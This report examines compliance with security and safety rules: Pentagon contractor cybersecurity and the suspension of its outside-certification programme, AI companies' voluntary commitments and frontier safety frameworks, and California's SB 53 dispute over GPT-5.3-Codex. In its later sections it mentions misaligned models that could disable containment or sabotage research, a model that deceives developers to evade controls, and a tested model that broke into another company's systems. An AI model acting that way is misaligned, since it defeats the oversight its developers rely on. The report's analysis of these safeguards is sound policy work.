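The standard has 110 requirements, ranging from staff training to multi-factor authentication. Under the Pentagon's scoring method, a company starts with 110 points and loses five for each unmet requirement that could expose its whole network, three for each with a more limited effect, and one for each of the rest. The deductions can total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

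A company that met every requirement except MFA would score 105, while an Australian agency in the same position would be at Level Zero. The contract still requires all 110 measures, but a score of 105 looks reassuring even though the company lacks one of the most important.

For almost three years, companies did not have to report a score. The Pentagon began requiring one in late 2020, but only for contracts awarded or extended after 30 November of that year, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022). Companies calculate the score themselves and enter it in a Pentagon database.

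### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon's inspector general first checked contractors' networks at the request of the Secretary of Defense, after contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents in just over three years. The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate the contracts of only nine, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a notice from the defence trade association NDIA. Inside Defense reported that the auditors found contractors did not consistently implement requirements such as multifactor authentication, and that the military services and defence agencies had no process for checking whether they did. Two of the audit's recommendations were still open in May 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2019).

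The 2022 audit found all ten of the research contractors it covered in breach of the standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ten is a small sample, but it is enough to make a high compliance rate unlikely. If half of all such contractors had complied, the chance of ten random picks all failing would be about one in 1,000. If a quarter had complied, it would be about one in 18. Assuming the ten were typical, the result therefore fits a compliance rate anywhere from zero to roughly a quarter. Australian agencies' rate of 22 per cent is within that range, though contractors have 110 requirements to meet and the agencies have eight.

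The Pentagon still holds contractors to the 2020 edition of NIST's standard, although NIST published a new one in 2024. A rising standard therefore can't explain these failures, though it explains part of Australia's.

The Pentagon also has its own assessment centre for contractors. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) gives no pass rate for the contractors the centre has checked, but it does give a figure for companies that want to certify contractors. These companies must first pass the centre's assessment against the same 110 requirements, and 106 had done so by December 2025. They specialise in security, and GAO does not report how many failed, but they show that private firms can meet the whole standard when they cannot operate without doing so.

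### MORSECORP's score

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a near-perfect score of 104 to the Pentagon's database. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, 11 months after hearing from the consultant and three months after the government subpoenaed it.

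The two scores are too far apart to reflect a disagreement over borderline cases. A score of 104 allows for at most six missing requirements. A score of −142 means that at least 51 were missing, because each missing requirement lowers the score by at most five points.

MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements between January 2018 and February 2023. For the first three of those years it had no consolidated security plan for each system, and until September 2022 it used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the government's security requirements. Since the admitted shortfall ends in February 2023, the company may have finished implementing the requirements before it corrected its score.

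In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million under the False Claims Act, a law against knowingly submitting false claims for government money. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. MORSECORP's own head of security, Kevin Berich, sued it in January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The whistleblower's share was $851,000, or 18.5 per cent. The Justice Department's account, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts), mentions the consultant and the whistleblower but no Pentagon check of the score.

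The case was the first settlement over a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025). Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) reports that it was also the ninth cyber settlement since the Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and that the two largest were for $11 million each.

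Nine settlements are few for an industry in which, according to ExecutiveGov, about 80,000 contractors need certification against the 110 requirements. Even if all nine had involved companies from that group, a contractor's chance of being one of them would have been about one in 9,000 over some three and a half years. At $4.6 million each, the settlements would average roughly $500 per contractor, while meeting the standard can cost hundreds of thousands. The estimate leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and investigations still under way, and the risk is much higher for a company whose head of security knows its real score. Still, the low average cost helps explain why the threat of a large penalty did not close the gap.

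The Act is also better suited to punishing deception than poor security. A company that openly reports a score of −142 may lose its contract, but it gives prosecutors much less evidence of fraud. This kind of liability should therefore improve the accuracy of reports more than the security behind them. The same may be true in California, which can now fine AI developers for false statements about their safety frameworks.

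### Certification by outsiders

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because contractors' self-assessments were unreliable. It announced the programme in 2019, simplified it after companies complained about cost and complexity, and began writing it into contracts on 10 November 2025. For most contractors, CMMC requires proof that the security measures already required of them are in place, but adds no new measures.

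CMMC has three levels, which depend on how sensitive a company's data is:

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. Companies check themselves against 15 requirements every year.
- **Level 2** covers sensitive unclassified information and uses the 110 requirements. Under the original plan, companies with defence-related information of this kind would need an outside assessment every three years.
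- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and the Pentagon's own centre does the assessment.

At every level, a company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

Outside assessors examine policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected measures. A company without the right certificate could not win a covered contract, so failure would be costly even before any attack. An agency that gets a poor rating from its inspector general, by contrast, keeps operating.

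The Pentagon planned four phases:

| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 2025 | Self-assessment as a condition of new contracts | In force |
| II | November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

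The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, suspended Phase II and all later milestones on 13 July 2026, four months before Phase II was due. It announced the suspension in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Some programmes had already begun requiring outside certification. The department told contracting officers to remove that requirement from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

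The programme had already been largely on hold from 2022 until well into 2024 while officials finished the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. Nearly nine years after the requirements took effect, most contractors still vouch for their own compliance, with government assessors checking a selection.

### Too few assessors

In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. Certifying 80,000 companies every three years would take about 26,700 assessments a year, so each lead assessor would have to complete 92 a year, or nearly two a week. The phases would have spread out the first round, but not enough for the available assessors to keep up. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*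 (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessment organisations rather than about 100.

There is no good public count of certified companies. SamSearch's *ISACA Establishes CMMC Certification Framework for Cybersecurity Assessors*, which summarises an online forum post, gives a figure of fewer than 1,500 companies assessed by mid-2026. This is weak evidence, but if the figure is about right, less than 2 per cent of the companies that would need an assessment had received one.

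GAO had warned about the shortage in March 2026. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not assessed outside risks such as this one because the department could not control them, and that senior officials could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that using too many could defeat the programme's purpose. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks and suspended Phase II four months later.

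Suspending the phase may worsen the shortage of assessors. People train for the job because they expect companies to need them, and every delay gives them less reason to expect that.

Assessors also need checking. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) recommended that the body which authorises assessment organisations use employment records to confirm that the certified assessors and quality reviewers these organisations list actually work for them.

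### The argument over cost

Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defence industry, and cost is their main objection. The Pentagon estimated that a first Level 2 certification would cost a small company about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that would go to the assessors, and most of the rest would cover the company's own preparation. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimated that total costs could reach about $594,000.

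Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes. The Pentagon left out the cost of the security measures, reasoning that contractors had been required to have them since 2017. If both estimates are right, a company facing the full $594,000 would spend about five-sixths of it on meeting and maintaining the standard, which it had already promised to do, and the rest on proving compliance.

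Contractors' own comments support this. The Pentagon asked industry for its views after the suspension. Internal summaries of 997 responses often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which data needed protection, and some also mentioned assessors' fees, according to a Federal News Network investigation summarised in Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* similarly judged that companies' difficulty in meeting the existing standards was probably part of the reason for the halt.

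Small firms have a stronger case when they complain about who has to comply. Large "prime" contractors often demand Level 2 from subcontractors that do not handle sensitive data, in case those subcontractors need to handle it later. The Pentagon also labels such data inconsistently, so a company may protect more of its network than it needs to.

In March 2025 a Pentagon official named Bostjanick said contractors could build the cost into their prices: "They're going to pass it on to the government" (Federal News Network, *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative*, 2025). That works less well for a newcomer, which has to pay for new systems and an assessment before it wins any work. CSIS suggests government loans that companies could repay through their contracts, and several states already offer grants. Such funding would deal with the cash problem without removing the check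 on companies' claims.

By July 2026 the Pentagon had come to agree with the contractors. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly, in a memo quoted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026). In September she added that compliance is only a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security", and that CMMC left out the machinery on production lines, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).

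Davies is right that a company can pass an assessment and be insecure a month later. But the current arrangement relies mainly on a self-assessment every three years, which has the same problem and usually rests on weaker evidence. She acknowledged that the Pentagon still has to work out how to show that contractors follow the rules.

More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses supported the pause, though companies that would have had to pay for assessments had an obvious reason to respond. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Its ideas included clearer labelling of data, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower Phase II, but the Pentagon had not set a new date.

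### Contractors since the suspension

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-assessed scores reached a record high in 2026, yet contractors doubted that the scores were accurate. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys published in August, both run by companies that sell security services to contractors. They also found that confidence was rising while the ability to prove compliance lagged. The lawyers Ramish and Prince argue that the suspension may increase the risk of fraud claims, because the government will again depend on what companies say about themselves.

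Many contractors are carrying on despite the pause. In a survey by Redspin, a firm that carries out these assessments, 78 per cent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had Level 2, while 22 per cent had delayed or slowed down. Prime contractors may be part of the reason. Only 23 per cent were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and 40 per cent had not decided, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. A subcontractor may therefore still need a certificate to keep its largest customer, even though the Pentagon has stopped asking for one.

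## Voluntary AI safety promises from 2023 on, and how they were kept

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders (red-teaming);
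2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
7. research the risks of AI to society;
8. use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change.

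Defence contractors risk losing money if they lie about their security. The White House commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them, and the government set up no system to monitor compliance. It also never specified how much a company had to do to meet each commitment, so a promise to "protect children" could mean almost anything.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. On model weights, for instance, they asked whether a company kept them in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it.

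The researchers answered the 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. No company met all 30 indicators, so none would have passed under Australia's all-or-nothing rule.

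Companies scored lowest on model weight security, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One results table puts the average at 23 per cent because it lists Palantir with full marks, while the text lists it with none.) Some of the low scorers do little model development and so had few weights to protect. Other scores were too high. Eight companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images although they made no models that produce either, which added 13 percentage points to each company's total.

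The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. The individual scores support this. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and they averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September group's average, so signing early probably had little effect in itself.

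### When a company publishes nothing

The main objection to the study is that it treats a lack of public disclosure as failure, although only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights very well, keep the details secret for good reason, and still score zero.

Wang and colleagues accept that this can happen. They argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public and said they supported transparency. This method also lets each company improve its score by publishing more. On secrecy, at least one company had earned each of the three points on weight security, which suggests that others could say more without helping thieves.

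This is a good argument for holding companies to account, but the 52 per cent is closer to the share of promises for which a company had published some evidence than to a measure of what companies do. The scores may be too low for companies that disclose little and too high for those that publish a lot. A policy document could earn a point here, though the Australian Signals Directorate's assessment guide would grade it as "poor" evidence. The researchers also gave credit for useful steps even when a company did other things that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

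A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, for example, but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the commitment was so vague that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities.

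### The Seoul deadline

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

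*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists the date of every public version of these frameworks. By the end of the summit, ten of the 20 companies had published one, and xAI had published a draft. Nvidia followed six days later. The other eight had published no framework of the promised kind.

| Company | First published | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
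| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | June 2024 | Version 2.0, July 2026 |
| Magic | July 2024 | No new version |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | No new version |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Revised February 2026 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | No new version |
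| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Finished August 2025; revised June 2026 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | No new version |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | No new version |
| IBM | – | Only a summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | – | Only a framework for AI on its devices |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | – | No framework |

The deadline seems to have prompted many companies to publish. Five of the ten did so in the nine days before it, much as American agencies fixed flaws faster once they had a deadline. Nvidia has some excuse for being late, since the British government added the most recent signatories to its official list only on 7 February 2025.

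The eight companies that missed the deadline by more than a few days still had no suitable framework in March 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They remained off the list that December, and in September 2026 Zhu still counted only twelve companies with frameworks. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, but also Mistral in France and IBM in the United States.

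Forty per cent of the signatories did not keep the simplest part of their promise, which was to write a document and put it online. Some of them may no longer build models advanced enough to need a framework, but the promise included no such exception, and Mistral and Zhipu still train large models.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Whether a company has published a framework is also a poor measure of how much it has promised. The most recent independent comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

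These industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied its peers' best practice there would score 75 per cent, while the median was 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, a standard practice in many other industries.

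The frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, yet all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

Vague wording makes a framework easier to comply with. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without ever pausing. A high compliance rate would therefore mean little unless readers also checked what was promised, and a company with a detailed framework could look worse than one that promised almost nothing.

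The comparison covers documents, not what companies do in practice. It is also partly out of date, because six of the twelve companies have published new versions since it came out in December 2025.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's original framework ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may release it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too.

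This change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The new version puts more weight on judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. An internal group of safety leaders advises on this, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Another change loosened OpenAI's Preparedness Framework more clearly. OpenAI stopped using the framework to manage the risk that models could manipulate people. It said it would instead address that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a sharper focus on the risks that matter most as the reason for the overall revision.

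OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure themselves against their competitors, standards could fall across the industry.

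OpenAI announced that change, but Zhu found that its list of twelve changes omitted another. The 2023 version committed OpenAI to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models, whereas the 2025 version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, found the revised framework better organised and much better on the danger posed inside the company by misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewer also thought it did not say how reliable the safeguards had to be, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The framework's wording later became important in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

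In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to an unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during testing, and to signs that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra* and said the model needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 threshold was therefore specific enough to apply to a real model, even though OpenAI had already decided that the framework as a whole was out of date.

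### Anthropic's 2026 revision

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in September 2023 to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place. Under a later version, if a model in training turned out to be capable enough to need stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would stop training it until that protection was ready.

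Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

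The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than it had hoped, and some safeguards that future models might need could be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting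 model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The first reason is a legitimate one for changing the policy. Nobody could have known in 2023 how hard these tests would be to interpret, and a policy that depends on a clear result needs to change if there isn't one. Unclear results justify setting better thresholds or acting with more caution, but they don't explain why a pause should depend on what competitors are doing.

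The other reasons show that the promise had become hard to keep, but not that it was wrong. A company promises to pause if safeguards fall behind because it expects that they might. The Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky made no exception for close competition. But the Seoul commitments let signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic broke them.

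Anthropic's best argument is that pausing alone might not make anyone safer if less careful companies carried on. This may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without an exception for that case.

Even some critics gave the company credit for being open. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that it was better to do so officially than to break them silently later. Anthropic was less open about the details. It usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not for this revision, its largest. Zhu counted 86 significant changes and found that Anthropic's explanation did not mention 27 of them, even in general terms. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

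Anthropic has since tightened parts of the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had met two of its new safety goals by April. Later that month, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. METR's *Published company policies* still listed the July 2026 version of the policy as current in November.

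### Learning and weakening

Other companies made smaller changes, which Zhu documents by comparing the old and new texts:

| Revision | Before | After | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubled progress as an example | The same threshold without a number | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | To match regulation |
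| Meta, April 2026 | No outside release of a "high" risk model | Release allowed if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Listed the change |
| xAI, June 2026 | Release only if a model lies in fewer than half the cases on a certain test | Acceptable risk defined without that number | None |

Meta's change may be reasonable, because a dangerous model with good safeguards can be safer than a mediocre one without them. The changes at Google DeepMind and xAI are harder to defend. Each company removed a number, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and neither company's explanation shows that its number was wrong.

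Zhu traced the changes in twelve revisions by seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments were included and all counted as strengthening, those 230 changes would be just under half of the total. Neither figure is quite fair, because both give every change equal weight, and a new promise to publish a report does not make up for removing a promise to pause.

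Companies also disclosed less about changes that weakened their frameworks. Readers could not properly identify 70 per cent of these changes from the company's explanation, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In many of these cases, the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. These figures exclude xAI because it published no explanations.

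Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. The models' classifications differed fairly often on whether a company had properly announced a change, so the figures on openness are less certain than those on weakening. The classification does not seem biased in Anthropic's favour, since Zhu's final figures count 56 of the company's 60 changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 as weakening.

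A count like this cannot show whether a company had a good reason to relax a rule. It helps to ask whether the company learned that the old rule was a bad one, and whether outsiders can still check the new one. Timing also matters, because a company that relaxes a rule just before it would have to follow it has an obvious motive.

Some examples from Anthropic's record are hard to classify as kept or broken promises. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, and it extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible, but a three-day delay is weak evidence that it needed another three months.

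In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections against theft and misuse that the policy required for more capable models. That month it also revised the security standard to no longer require defending against sophisticated insiders. The old version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what the company could defend against, but it also made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

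Companies sometimes tighten their own rules, as the Australian Signals Directorate did with the Essential Eight. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

Defenders of voluntary commitments say companies can adopt them much faster than governments can pass laws. Anthropic published its policy on severe risks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar ones within eight months. By the time California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, twelve companies had such policies. If governments had waited for legislation, these companies might have had no published policy on severe risks during a period of rapid progress.

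Voluntary rules are also easier to correct. If a legislature had written the 2023 thresholds into law, it might have taken years to fix the problems Anthropic found with its tests. Companies can try different methods, see which work, and use the same approach in several countries.

Anthropic also says the policy changed its behavior. Because the policy required certain safeguards before new models could launch, staff across the company treated them as urgent, and Anthropic built better filters to stop people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards did go into use, and some other developers have since built similar filters. It is one of the clearest cases of a developer carrying out an important safety promise. By Anthropic's account the burden was reasonable, so the case is weaker evidence of what the company would do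 if keeping a promise meant falling behind competitors.

The frameworks have also given lawmakers something to work from. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have such frameworks. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that one of the main advantages of voluntary commitments was that they let policymakers see a prototype before writing a law.

A legal minimum can lead companies that were doing less to improve, but it can also give the others a reason to do no more than it requires. Microsoft, for example, moved its reviews from every six months to every twelve, citing regulation. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year.

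Some companies still do more than they have to. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. This could provide much better evidence than the public documents that Wang and colleagues had to use, but it is a pilot that OpenAI need not continue.

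## California's SB 53 and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch".

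*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 lets frontier developers design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for the government to check their claims. Australia did the opposite with the Essential Eight, where the government wrote the measures and left most agencies to assess themselves.

### What the law requires

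SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
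| Publish any material change, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | By the model's release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
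| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All | Always |
| Make no such statement about compliance with the framework | Large developers | Always |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

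The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law sets no threshold of its own and requires no particular safeguard.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, so a developer would usually not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

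A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers or explain how to count violations. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. Employees who manage catastrophic risks can report violations, and the law protects them from retaliation, but they cannot sue over the violation itself and keep a share of the money recovered, as MORSECORP's head of security did.

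The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company at risk of a fine, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so the maximum fine is like a one-dollar fine for someone with $730,000.

### The safeguards OpenAI did not have

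OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

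The framework requires OpenAI to protect such a model against theft, prevent customers from misusing it, and guard against misaligned behaviour when its own staff use it on a large scale. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might disable the systems meant to contain it, or sabotage OpenAI's research.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the dispute could become the first test of SB 53.

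OpenAI had nearly conceded the facts in its system card, so the dispute was mostly about whether the rule applied. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, but the monitoring was asynchronous and could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI wrote that this fell short of what "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

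In the same system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

### The wording and the two readings

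Four passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bear on the question:

| Passage | Wording | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project |
| Risks of High cyber capability, in the same row of the table | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass controls could undermine OpenAI's handling of all other risks | OpenAI |
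| Potential response to long-range autonomy | If a model is High in any tracked category, require a misalignment safeguards report | Either |
| Arguments that safeguards against misalignment are sufficient | Include the model's "lack of autonomous capability" | Mostly the Midas Project |

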